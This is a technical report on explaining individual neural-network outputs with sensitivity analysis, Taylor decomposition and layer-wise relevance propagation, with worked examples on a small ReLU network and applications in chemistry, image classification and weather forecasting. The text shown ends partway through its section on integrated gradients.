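# Explaining neural network outputs with sensitivity analysis, Taylor decomposition and layer-wise relevance propagation

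## What it means to explain one output of a neural network

Sensitivity analysis, Taylor decomposition and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) are attribution methods, which give each input feature of a model a score for its part in one output. The features may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a document or the readings of a set of instruments. The score R_i of feature i is called its relevance score, and a relevance map, or heatmap, shows the scores as colours over the input. Researchers developed these methods because nobody can tell from a neural network's millions of weights which parts of an input mattered to its answer. High accuracy can come from artefacts in the data, as Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) warn in their tutorial *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, so in medicine or self-driving cars someone has to check that the model relies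 on the right features.

### The parts of a network

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by the weight of that connection, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The usual function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which keeps positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A layer is a group of neurons that take their inputs from the layer before, and a deep network is a stack of such layers. In a network that sorts inputs into classes, the last layer produces one number per class, called the logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.

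The gradient of an output is the list of its partial derivatives, one for each input. Each derivative is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. The backpropagation algorithm computes the gradient by applying the chain rule one layer at a time, from the output back to the input. Engineers use it in training to adjust the weights. For attribution, they keep the weights fixed and take the derivatives with respect to the inputs.

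Montavon and colleagues define an explanation as the collection of features, in a domain that people can make sense of, that contributed to a decision for a given example. Pixels and words are such features, but the coordinates of a word embedding, the list of numbers that represents a word inside a network, are not. Some features make sense only to some people. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a small network that predicted a batch of concrete would be weak. Too little cement and too low an age contributed to this prediction, and a large quantity of blast furnace slag partly offset them. Anyone can understand the contributions of cement and age, but the contribution of slag is meaningful only to a reader who knows concrete.

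In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) use "attribution" for splitting one prediction into a contribution per feature, and reserve "explanation" for a wider family that also includes, for example, counterfactual cases. The three methods in this report are all attribution methods, and none of them describes the network's inner workings. Montavon and colleagues call their aim a functional understanding, an account of how the output depends on the input that leaves aside what the neurons in between represent. LRP passes through every layer, but its result is still a list of scores for the inputs.

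### Two questions about one output

Suppose a linear model scores photographs for whether they show a car by adding up two features, each multiplied by its weight. In one photograph, the headlight feature has weight 1 and value 4. The number plate feature has weight 3 and value 0, because no plate is visible. The output is 1·4 + 3·0 = 4.

Montavon and colleagues use two questions to distinguish sensitivity analysis from methods that divide up the output. Sensitivity analysis addresses the question "What would make this picture more, or less, a car?" Here the answer is the number plate, because one unit of it would add 3 to the score, while one more unit of headlight would add only 1. The other methods address the question "What makes this picture a car?" The answer is the headlights, which supply all 4 points. In the linear case, sensitivity depends only on the weight and is measured as |w_i|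 or, in another common version, w_i², as Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016) note in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*. A contribution is the weight times the input value, w_i·x_i, so a feature contributes only if it is present in the input and matters to the model.

The same distinction applies to images. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe a photograph of a rooster partly hidden behind yellow flowers. The flower pixels can have high sensitivity, because changing them in the right way would uncover more of the bird and raise the score, but yellow flowers are not evidence of a rooster. A map of contributions marks the red comb and wattle. Samek and Müller, who helped to develop LRP, prefer the question about contributions, but the question about sensitivity is useful to an engineer who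 wants stronger concrete next time and needs to know what would change the prediction.

Contributions have a property that sensitivities lack: in a linear model without a bias they add up to the output. The general name for this is conservation,

R_1 + R_2 + … + R_d = f(x),

where d is the number of features and f(x) is the output under explanation. Conservation lets a reader treat a score as a share, so that a feature with 2 points out of 4 accounts for half the output. It is a weak requirement by itself. A method that handed the entire output to the top left pixel of every photograph would satisfy it perfectly.

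A cruder way to score a feature, which needs no calculus, is to remove that feature alone, usually by setting it to zero, and measure how much the output drops. This drop is called the leave-one-out effect. In the car example it is 4 for the headlights and 0 for the number plate, the same as their contributions. Samek and colleagues prove in the 2020 review that leave-one-out effects equal contributions for every linear model without a bias. For these models, a Taylor decomposition around the zero input and the simplest form of LRP also give the same scores, w_i·x_i. Most of the difficulty in this subject arises when the model is nonlinear.

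### Which number to explain

A network with a thousand classes has a thousand logits and a thousand probabilities, but an attribution method divides up only one number at a time, so the user has to choose that number before choosing a method. It is usually the logit of a class, its probability, or the difference between the logits of two classes. An invented linear classifier illustrates how much this choice matters. It has two classes, car and locomotive, and its input is a picture that contains three features, each with value 1.

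| Feature | Contribution to car logit | Contribution to locomotive logit | Contribution to car minus locomotive | Leave-one-out effect on probability of car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Rails | 1 | 3 | −2 | −0.22 |
| Windscreen | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.61 |
| Output | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0.73 |

Rails count in favour of the car if the car logit is the target, and against it once the locomotive enters the comparison. Wheels make up a third of the car logit and nothing of the difference or the probability, because they raise both logits equally. (The effects in the last column add up to 0.39 and not to 0.73, since the softmax is not linear.)

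Samek and colleagues found the same reversal in a real image classifier, using a picture of a passenger car and a locomotive. When they explained the logit for "passenger car" with LRP, both vehicles received positive relevance. When they explained the log-odds of "passenger car" against all other classes, the locomotive's relevance became negative. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018), plain LRP produced nearly the same map for "zebra" as for "African elephant" in a picture of both animals. The maps became distinct only when the method contrasted the classes.

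The reason lies in the derivative of the softmax, which Lerma and Lucas (2023) work out in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* Write z_k for the logit of class k and y_k for its probability. For any input x, their formula rearranges to

∂y_c/∂x = y_c · Σ_k y_k · (∂z_c/∂x − ∂z_k/∂x).

The effect of an input on the probability of class c is thus a weighted sum of contrasts between c and every other class, with more weight on the more probable classes. An input that raises all the logits at the same rate has no effect on this probability. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) contains a corresponding theorem for whole maps made with Grad-CAM, which scores regions of an image from the gradients at a late layer.

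Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, measured how much the choice between explaining a logit and explaining a probability matters, using photographs of birds for which the network gave the second most likely species a probability above 0.1. Maps for the logits of the top two species looked much alike and differed mainly in intensity, while maps for the two probabilities were almost complementary. They then blurred everything except the regions that a Grad-CAM map marked as positive for the second species. The probability of that species relative to the top one rose from 0.29 to 0.46 with the map for the logit and to 0.76 with the map for the probability. Each explanation was still a fair guide to its own target. When they nudged pixels in the direction of each explanation, the logit's own gradient raised the logit, whereas the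 contrastive version raised the probability and the accuracy.

Researchers still disagree about which target is best. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), an early paper on sensitivity maps for image networks, used logits. It also generated images that a network would score highly for a class, and found that a high probability could come from suppressing the other classes, which makes it weak evidence about the class itself. Logits also avoid a practical problem, which is that the gradient of the probability almost vanishes when the network is nearly certain. At y_c = 0.999, the derivative of the probability with respect to its own logit is about 0.001.

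In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) object to explaining logits through their gradients. Adding any one function of the input to every logit leaves the probabilities and decisions unchanged, but it changes each logit's gradient by the gradient of the added function. Two classifiers that behave identically can therefore have entirely different gradient maps for the same logit. Srinivas and Fleuret grant that the logit gradients of ordinary trained networks look structured, but suspect that they reflect what the network has learned about the data distribution more than how it tells the classes apart. Lerma and Lucas generally favor explaining probabilities, except with methods that suffer from vanishing gradients.

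The difference between two logits avoids both problems, since the added function cancels and there is no softmax to saturate. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) uses this margin to test whether a visual concept supports one class, suppresses the other, or does both. The user must choose the second class, and the scores apply only to that comparison. The margin seems to be the best target for answering "why this class and not that one?"

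Language models offer still more possible targets to explain, because they produce an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) explains the logit of a wrong token minus the logit of an alternative. *DeltaTrace* (2026) scores how probable a fixed stretch of the answer is under the model, measures how much the score drops when prompt tokens are masked, and divides the drop among those tokens. The choice of target matters even for a single token. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) explained the same tokens in answers to 120 questions using their logit, probability and log-probability as targets, and compared the resulting rankings of the prompt tokens. The rank correlations, where 1 means identical order, were 0.62 between logit and probability, 0.57 between logit and log-probability, and 0.47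 between probability and log-probability.

The last figure is surprising because, at any single input, the gradients of a probability and of its logarithm differ only by a positive factor, which cannot change a ranking. But Nguyen used Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. The factor changes along that path, so the rankings can differ. Sarpong and Commey put the model and the scalar output at the top of their ten-item checklist for reporting attributions, and these results support that choice.

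### A network small enough to work by hand

The example network has three inputs, two ReLU neurons and no biases, and its output f is the sum of the two neurons:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2 + 4·x3)

h2 = max(0, x1 + 2·x2)

f = h1 + h2

The network has a single output, which can stand for a logit, so that output is the target. The input to explain is x = (3, 1, 0). The first neuron receives 3 − 1 + 0 = 2 and the second receives 3 + 2 = 5. Both sums are positive, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged. Hence h1 = 2, h2 = 5 and f = 7.

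Setting one input at a time to zero gives the leave-one-out effects.

| Input removed | h1 | h2 | f | Leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 5 | 7 | – |
| x1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| x2 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| x3 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 0 |

The effects are 5, 1 and 0, which sum to 6, not 7. The difference comes from the ReLU in h1. Without x1, the sum inside that neuron is −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. If h1 had fallen to −1 instead, the output would have dropped by 6 rather than 5, and the effects would have summed to 7.

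Leave-one-out effects can also add up to more than the output. Sarpong and Commey discuss the product f = x1·x2 at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. Removing either factor reduces the output to 0, so the two effects add up to 2. In both cases the inputs act jointly, and removing them one at a time cannot show how to divide their joint effect between them. It is also not always clear what removing an input means. Setting it to zero is natural in the example network, but a blank patch in a photograph is itself a visible feature, so some researchers fill the gap with plausible image content.

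The three methods are alternatives to this procedure. Sensitivity analysis needs only the gradient of f at x. It will rank x3 first because that input has the largest weight, even though its value is 0 and removing it changes nothing. Taylor decomposition also needs a root point, a reference input at which f is zero or nearly zero. It scores each input by multiplying its distance from that point by the derivative there. Layer-wise relevance propagation needs access to the network's layers. It starts with the output of 7 and passes it back through h1 and h2. Each neuron divides what it receives among its inputs according to a propagation rule that the user must choose.

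## Computing a sensitivity map from the gradient

Sensitivity analysis scores each input by the size of the output's partial derivative with respect to it. For a neural network this takes one forward pass and one backward pass. In the forward pass, the user runs the network on the input, stores the value of every neuron and picks the output to explain, such as the logit of one class. The backward pass is backpropagation, starting with a derivative of 1 at that output. At each connection the algorithm multiplies the derivative by the weight. At each ReLU it keeps the derivative if the neuron was active, meaning that its sum was positive, and otherwise replaces it with zero. The numbers that reach the inputs are the gradient. The user then turns each derivative into a score, either by taking its absolute value or by squaring it:

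R_i = (∂f/∂x_i)²

Both versions rank the inputs in the same order, but squaring exaggerates the differences.

A colour image has three derivatives per pixel, one each for red, green and blue, but a map shows one score per pixel. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value of the three, while Montavon and colleagues suggest adding up the squares of all three. A pixel with derivatives 0.3, −0.4 and 0 thus gets 0.4 from the maximum and 0.25 from the sum of squares. A few pixels usually have derivatives so large that the rest of the map looks black, so *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) recommends capping the values at about the 99th percentile.

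The squared scores add up to the squared length of the gradient,

R_1 + R_2 + … + R_d = ‖∇f(x)‖²,

and not to f(x). They divide up how steep the function is at x, which has no fixed relation to how high it is. Adding 100 to the output of a network would leave every score as it was.

### The example network

At x = (3, 1, 0) both neurons of the example network are active, so each derivative is the sum of two weights.

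| Input | Value | Derivative through h1 | Derivative through h2 | Total derivative | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| x2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| x3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 16 |

The scores sum to 21, while the output is 7. The absent input x3 takes 16 of the 21, which is the correct answer to the question that sensitivity analysis addresses. Adding 0.1 to x3 raises the output from 7 to 7.4, whereas the same step in x1 gives 7.2 and in x2 only 7.1. The ranking misleads only a reader who takes it for a division of the 7. (Gradient × input, which multiplies each derivative by the input's value, gives x3 nothing.)

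The gradient describes the network's behavior only near x. If x3 falls from 0 to −0.5, the output drops from 7 to 5, as the derivative predicts. At that point h1 switches off, and lowering x3 further has no effect. Extrapolating the derivative to x3 = −1 gives 3, but the network outputs 5.

Scores also depend on units. If we record x3 in a unit ten times smaller, its values grow tenfold, and its weight must shrink from 4 to 0.4 to keep the network's output the same. The score of x3 then falls from 16 to 0.16, which moves it from first place to last. So when inputs have different units, such as kilograms of cement and days of age, it makes sense to rescale each one to a standard deviation of 1 before comparing scores.

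Squares and absolute values discard the sign of the derivative, which is often worth keeping. With signs, the gradient predicts the effect of a small combined change:

change in f ≈ Σ_i (∂f/∂x_i) · (change in x_i)

For changes of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.05 in the three inputs, the predicted change in the output is 0.2 − 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, and the network's output rises from 7 to 7.3. The sign of a derivative is harder to use in photographs. Smilkov and colleagues note that a dark ball on a bright background gives negative derivatives and a white ball on a dark background gives positive ones, though both are evidence of a ball. They got clearer maps of ordinary photographs by taking absolute values, but found the sign informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black in their dataset.

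### From chemistry to photographs

Scientists used sensitivity analysis on learned models before applying it to image networks. Montavon and colleagues list medical diagnosis and ecological modelling among the early applications. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) turned it into a general method for explaining single predictions. For a two-class classifier, they define the explanation as the gradient of the positive class's probability with respect to the input, keeping the sign of each component. If a classifier outputs only labels, they fit a smooth approximation to it and differentiate that.

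Baehrens and colleagues mainly tested their method on mutagenicity, the tendency of a chemical to damage DNA. They trained a Gaussian process classifier, a statistical model whose predicted probabilities vary smoothly, on 2,000 compounds and explained its predictions for 4,512 others. The inputs were counts of 142 molecular substructures. Chemists already knew ten of these as toxicophores, which make a molecule mutagenic, and five as detoxicophores, which counteract them. Nine of the ten toxicophores had mostly positive derivatives, and the exception was rare in the data. All five detoxicophores had negative derivatives, and their mean rank was 138 when all 142 features were ranked by average derivative from highest to lowest.

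The method also found that epoxides, a group of toxicophores, had derivatives just below zero in steroids but positive derivatives in almost all other compounds. Toxicologists had reported in 1983 that steroids are immune to the toxic effect of epoxides. An average over all compounds would have hidden this exception. Sensitivity suits this problem well because a chemist improving a drug candidate needs to know what adding or removing a group would do, including groups the molecule does not yet contain.

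Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to deep image networks in 2013. They argued that, for images close to a given photograph, the class score is approximately a linear function of the pixels, with the derivatives as its weights. The pixels with the largest derivatives therefore need the smallest change to produce a given effect on the score. Simonyan and colleagues expected these pixels to lie on the object, but this is a further assumption, and it can fail, as the flowers in front of the rooster show.

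They tested the maps by using them to locate objects. Since a map often marked only the most distinctive part of an object, they extended the marked area to neighbouring regions of similar colour and drew a box around the result. In a 2013 competition, this method had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on images with marked object positions. Their network was trained only on class labels, so its gradients clearly carry information about where objects are, but this result doesn't show that the marked pixels are the evidence for the class.

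### Saturation

The function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 its derivative is zero, so x gets a score of zero, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Researchers call this saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced Integrated Gradients, uses this function to show that gradients violate the reasonable requirement that a feature should get a nonzero score if two inputs differ only in that feature and produce different outputs.

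The slope does not have to be exactly zero for this to matter. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which rises from 0 to 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1 but has a derivative of only 0.034 at x = 1.

Inactive neurons produce the same effect in the example network. At x = (1, 3, 0) the output is again 7, but the sum inside h1 is −2, so that neuron is off and the gradient is (1, 2, 0). The score of x3 falls from 16 to 0. Raising x3 to 1 would switch h1 on and increase the output to 9, so the zero score holds only for small changes in x3.

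Baehrens and colleagues proposed using second derivatives where the first ones vanish. At a local maximum of the probability, these show the axis along which the probability falls most steeply, but not which way to move along it. On a plateau, such as the function above at x = 2, the second derivatives are zero too. The more common remedy is to compare the input with a baseline, as Integrated Gradients does. Srinivas and Fleuret object in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) that the scores then depend on the baseline. Their alternative also gives scores to the biases. At x = 2 it assigns the whole output to the constant 1 in the formula and nothing to x, which is consistent but may not satisfy someone who wanted to know about x.

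### Noise, and averaging it away

Sensitivity maps of photographs tend to look like scattered dots. Samek and colleagues found that the map for a picture of a volcano had high scores in the empty sky. This may be because a function's slope can change a lot while its value barely changes. For the function max(x1, x2), the gradient is (1, 0) when x1 is larger and (0, 1) when x2 is, so when the two are nearly equal, a tiny change in the input can move the entire score from one feature to the other. A deep ReLU network has a vast number of points where the gradient jumps like this. Srinivas and Fleuret give a smooth example, in which adding 0.001·sin(10,000·x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.001 and its derivative by up to 10.

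Smilkov and colleagues observed these fluctuations in a trained image network. They moved in small steps from a photograph to a copy with so little added noise that people could not tell the two apart. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel varied widely.

Balduzzi and colleagues (2017) explain in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* why depth makes this worse. The derivative of a ReLU network is a sum over the paths from input to output that run only through active neurons. They assume that a typical input activates half the neurons in each layer, and that two typical inputs have a quarter of the neurons active in common. Half of the neurons active for one input are then also active for the other, so after L layers the two inputs share only 1/2^L of their active paths. The correlation between their gradients is also 1/2^L, or about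 0.001 for ten layers. Skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged, slow the decline to about 1/√L if the network also normalises the values in each layer. The analysis covers untrained networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the effect to shrink during training, so it identifies a likely source of noise in trained networks but does not measure it.

The remedy of Smilkov and colleagues, SmoothGrad, is to add random noise to the input many times and average the resulting gradients:

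SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ_k ∇f(x + ε_k)

Each ε_k is a separate sample of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Smilkov et al. recommend a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 samples. Apart from sampling error, the averaged gradient equals the gradient of a blurred copy of f, whose value at each point is an average of f around that point. For max(x1, x2), it is (0.5, 0.5) where the two inputs are equal and changes gradually on either side.

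Blurring also affects saturation. With σ = 0.5, about 2.3% of the noisy copies of x = 2 fall below 1, where the slope of the saturated function is 1, so the input's score rises from 0 to 0.023. With σ = 1, the score is 0.16. How relevant the input appears therefore depends partly on the user's choice of σ.

SmoothGrad maps look better, but it is less clear that they are more accurate. Smilkov and colleagues compared maps by eye on 200 images because they had no ground truth, and they acknowledge that the scattered pixels might affect the network's output. Adding noise can also produce invalid inputs, for example by making a white pixel brighter than white. *AdaptGrad* (2024) finds that these inputs cause up to 12.6% of the noise in SmoothGrad maps and adapts the sampling to avoid them. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) develops a common theory for SmoothGrad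 and its relatives NoiseGrad, which perturbs the weights instead of the input, and FusionGrad, which perturbs both.

Averaging works poorly when features of the map move. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) examines how slight perturbations to the input affect a weather network in 100 cases of rain. The prediction error stayed below 1.5%, but the location of the largest derivative shifted, three to four times as far for forecasts five steps ahead as for those one step ahead. A pixel-by-pixel average spreads this peak over several places.

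### Changing the gradient without changing a prediction

Srinivas and Fleuret object that logit gradients can change while the predicted probabilities stay the same, a problem that does not depend on noise or saturation. Suppose the output of the example network is the logit of one class among several, and we subtract 4·x3 from every logit. The probabilities stay the same for every input, and at x = (3, 1, 0) the logit is still 7 because x3 is zero. But its gradient is now (2, 1, 0), so x3, previously the top-ranked input, has a score of zero.

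Srinivas and Fleuret give a mathematical reason to suspect that logit gradients mainly reflect the data distribution. One can read the exponential of a class's logit as an unnormalised probability density over inputs, an implicit model of what members of that class look like. The logit gradient then points towards inputs that are more typical of the class. It would show sensible structure if this density happened to resemble the real data.

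To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One extra training term brought the implicit density closer to the data, another moved it further away, and a third penalised large gradients, which also improved the density. They then replaced the pixels with the smallest derivatives by the average colour and measured how much accuracy fell. They could identify an ordinary network's unimportant pixels more successfully with gradients from the networks with better densities than with the ordinary network's own gradients. The networks with worse densities had the noisiest maps.

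The results fit the hypothesis, but the terms that improve the density also make the function smoother, so part of the gain may come from less noise. Srinivas and Fleuret also cannot explain why ordinary training should produce a good implicit density. Their algebraic point still holds, and they advise against using logit gradients for interpretation.

### Where sensitivity is the right tool

Sensitivity analysis is the right choice for someone who wants to know how a change in the input would affect the output. Weather forecasters, for example, need to know where an error in today's measurements would most damage tomorrow's forecast, and where an extra observation would help most. For decades they have used adjoint sensitivity to find out. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) identifies adjoint sensitivity as the same quantity as the gradient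 map of a neural network.

A forecasting model turns the present state of the atmosphere into a future one. Its Jacobian J is the matrix of partial derivatives of every output with respect to every input. Multiplying J by a small change in the present state gives the resulting change in the forecast. The adjoint model multiplies the transpose of J by the gradient v of one forecast quantity, such as the air pressure over Ireland. The product Jᵀv gives the sensitivity of that quantity to every input. Backpropagation computes the same product for a neural network. Specialists have to write and maintain an adjoint for a physical model, while standard software differentiates a neural network automatically.

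*Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues, 2025) computes sensitivity maps for a network at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts that predicts weather directly from observations. The 12-hour temperature forecast for Kerguelen, a remote island in the southern Indian Ocean, was most sensitive to satellite measurements west of the island, where the prevailing wind comes from. For a storm that reached Ireland in November 2022, the sensitive region was further west in longer forecasts. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) uses the gradient to reduce forecast error, by tracing the error back through every six-hour step of Google DeepMind's GraphCast model and repeatedly adjusting the starting state.

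Such gradients describe how the network responds to changes in its inputs, which may differ from how the atmosphere responds. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, trained four networks on simulations of a fluid heated from below, for which they had an exact adjoint. All four forecast well, with average relative errors below about 0.12 even after 100 steps. But the cosine similarity between their gradients and the adjoint, where 1 means the same pattern, ranged from about 0.8 for the best network to 0.3 for the worst two, one of which was the second most accurate forecaster. When the inputs were perturbed, each network responded as its own gradient predicted, so the mismatch arose because the networks had learned the wrong dependencies, not because the gradients misdescribed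 them.

GraphCast has similar faults. Higgs and colleagues report that in 2026 Tian and co-workers compared GraphCast with a conventional weather model and found that it overestimated sensitivity to moisture about tenfold. A sensitivity map that an engineer uses to change a concrete recipe could be wrong in a similar way. Rerunning the network with the new recipe would confirm only what the network predicts, so the engineer also has to mix a batch and test it.

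## Splitting an output with a Taylor expansion

Taylor decomposition divides up the output itself. It starts from a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by its value at a chosen point plus one linear term per input. Around a point x̃ the expansion is

f(x) = f(x̃) + Σ_i (∂f/∂x_i at x̃) · (x_i − x̃_i) + ε

where the remainder ε is whatever the linear terms leave out. If x̃ is a root point, f(x̃) is zero and drops out. The linear terms are then the relevance scores:

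R_i = (∂f/∂x_i at x̃) · (x_i − x̃_i)

An input receives relevance only if its value differs from its value at the root and the output responds to it there.

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) proposed this decomposition for image classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, which also introduced LRP. Their classifiers give a positive output if an object is present and a negative one if it is absent. A root is therefore a point of maximal uncertainty, and the scores explain what separates the input from an undecided case. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, trace the decomposition to earlier work by the economists Bazen and Joutard, who generalised a method for splitting a gap between two groups, such as a wage gap, into parts.

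The remainder holds the second-order and higher terms. Most of these involve several inputs at once, so there is no obvious way to assign them to single inputs. In the earlier example, f = x1·x2 at (1, 1), both derivatives are zero at the root (0, 0), so both inputs get 0 and the remainder holds the entire output. Around the root (0, 1), x1 gets 1 and x2 gets 0, and the reverse holds around (1, 0).

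A 224 by 224 pixel image has more than a billion pairs of pixels, each with its own second-order term. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, reject higher-order expansions because they require so much computation. Most methods ignore the remainder, though some for language models use second-order corrections.

### Networks without biases

In a ReLU network without biases, the remainder vanishes for a suitable root. Multiplying the input by a positive number t multiplies every sum in the first layer by t without changing its sign, and the same happens in each later layer. The same neurons are therefore active at t·x as at x. The output at t·x is t·f(x), and the gradient is constant along the line from x to the origin, excluding the origin.

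The tutorial by Montavon and colleagues therefore places the root on this line, at a vanishingly small distance from the origin. The output there is practically zero, the gradient is the same as at x, and the difference x − x̃ is practically x. The scores become

R_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

which is gradient × input. It requires one backward pass and no search for a root. The example network has no biases, so the formula applies to it exactly.

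| Input | Value | Derivative | Sensitivity score | Gradient × input | Leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| x2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x3 | 0 | 4 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 21 | 7 | 6 |

Gradient × input gives (6, 1, 0), which adds up to the output of 7. The score of x1 is 1 higher than its leave-one-out effect because the ReLU in h1 cuts off that amount when x1 is removed. The score of x2 is the sum of −1 through h1 and 2 through h2.

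Other roots give different scores, even for this network. If the inputs can be negative, the nearest root to (3, 1, 0) is about (1.80, −0.90, −0.67), and expanding around it gives scores of 2.40, 1.90 and 2.70. These also add up to 7, but x3 now has the largest score, because its value is lower at the root than in the input. If the inputs cannot be negative, as with kilograms of cement, the origin is the only root and (6, 1, 0) is the only possible set of scores.

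Sensitivity analysis is an extreme case of the same expansion. Montavon, Bach and colleagues derive it by expanding around a point just next to x, in the direction in which the output falls fastest. In the example network, subtracting 0.01 times the gradient from x gives (2.98, 0.99, −0.04). The linear terms are 0.04, 0.01 and 0.16, which are the sensitivity scores divided by 100. They add up to 0.21. The remaining 6.79 of the output is the value of f at the expansion point, which is not assigned to any input.

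### One neuron with a bias

Most networks have biases, and a single neuron can illustrate their effect. The neuron g = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) outputs 2 for the input (2, 1), and both of its derivatives there are 1.

| Method | Root point | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | none | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Root on the line to the origin | (0.67, 0.33) | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 |
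| Nearest root | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Root with x2 unchanged | (0, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Gradient × input leaves out the bias of −1, so its scores add up to 3 instead of 2. The three root points lie on the line x1 + x2 = 1, where the neuron switches off. By convention, the derivative there is the one from the active side.

Expanding around the origin gives both inputs a score of zero and leaves the whole output in the remainder, because the neuron is off there and its output and gradient are both zero. Sixt and Landgraf (2022) make this point in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* to argue against the assumption that negative biases make the origin a valid root.

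They also give a general formula. Start at the input and move along some direction v until the neuron's sum reaches zero. If w_i are the weights, the scores are

R_i = g(x) · w_i·v_i / Σ_j w_j·v_j

The direction (2, 1) produces the second row of the table, (1, 1) the third and (1, 0) the fourth. The direction (5, −3) is equally valid, and it gives x1 a score of 5 and x2 a score of −3. Any two numbers that add up to 2 are a valid Taylor decomposition of this output. Ruling out negative inputs restricts the score of x1 to between 1 and 2, but this still leaves more than one decomposition, so the user has to choose the root on other grounds.

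### Why good roots are hard to find

For a photograph, a good root would be the same picture without the object. Montavon, Bach and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of a building surrounded by trees, using a copy with the building blurred out as the root. The difference x − x̃ is zero for the trees and the sky, so only the building's pixels can receive relevance.

Mathematically, this means finding the nearest root x̃, the valid input ξ that minimises ‖ξ − x‖² subject to f(ξ) = 0. For a smooth function, the gradient at x̃ points in the same direction as x − x̃, so no score is negative.

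The nearest root probably still shows the object. Samek and colleagues give an adversarial example, a reference image that looks the same as the original but produces a very different output. Such images exist because many tiny changes add up. Suppose each of 50,176 pixels has a derivative of either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the output would reduce it by about 5, although nobody could see the difference. A map based on such a root would divide the output according to this invisible pattern.

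The search is also difficult because it needs many evaluations of the network and, since the problem is not convex, may not find the nearest root. Bach and colleagues explain that following the gradient downhill from x is unreliable, since it can end at a local minimum where the output is still positive. They suggest taking examples that the classifier assigns to the opposite class and searching the line between x and each one for the point where the output crosses zero. The user then keeps the root with the smallest remainder, or averages over several good ones. But points on such a line are blends of two pictures, so these roots do not isolate the object either.

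The expansion is exact only if the root lies in the same linear region as the input, meaning a connected set of points with the same gradient. Sixt and Landgraf consider this the more general problem. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the depth of the network, so each one may be tiny, and if the root lies outside the input's region, the approximation error has no bound. In a network with biases, the region around an input may contain no root.

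This happens even with the saturated function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) at x = 2. The only root is x = 0, which lies outside the flat region around the input. The derivative at the root is 1, so the Taylor score is 1 · 2 = 2. This is twice the output of 1, so the remainder is −1.

Montavon, Bach and colleagues tried the nearest-root method on a small network that detects a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. They made the search easier by accepting any point where the output was below a tenth of its original value. The maps put most of the relevance on the correct digit, but the scores did not account for a large fraction of the output. Their solution, deep Taylor decomposition, expands each neuron separately, because the roots of a single neuron are easy to calculate. Integrated gradients avoids the problem by using a whole path of points.

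### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients compares the input x with a baseline x′, a reference input that the user chooses and that need not be a root. Its scores are

R_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂x_i at x′ + α·(x − x′)) dα

The integral is the average derivative along the straight line from the baseline to the input. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′) without a remainder.

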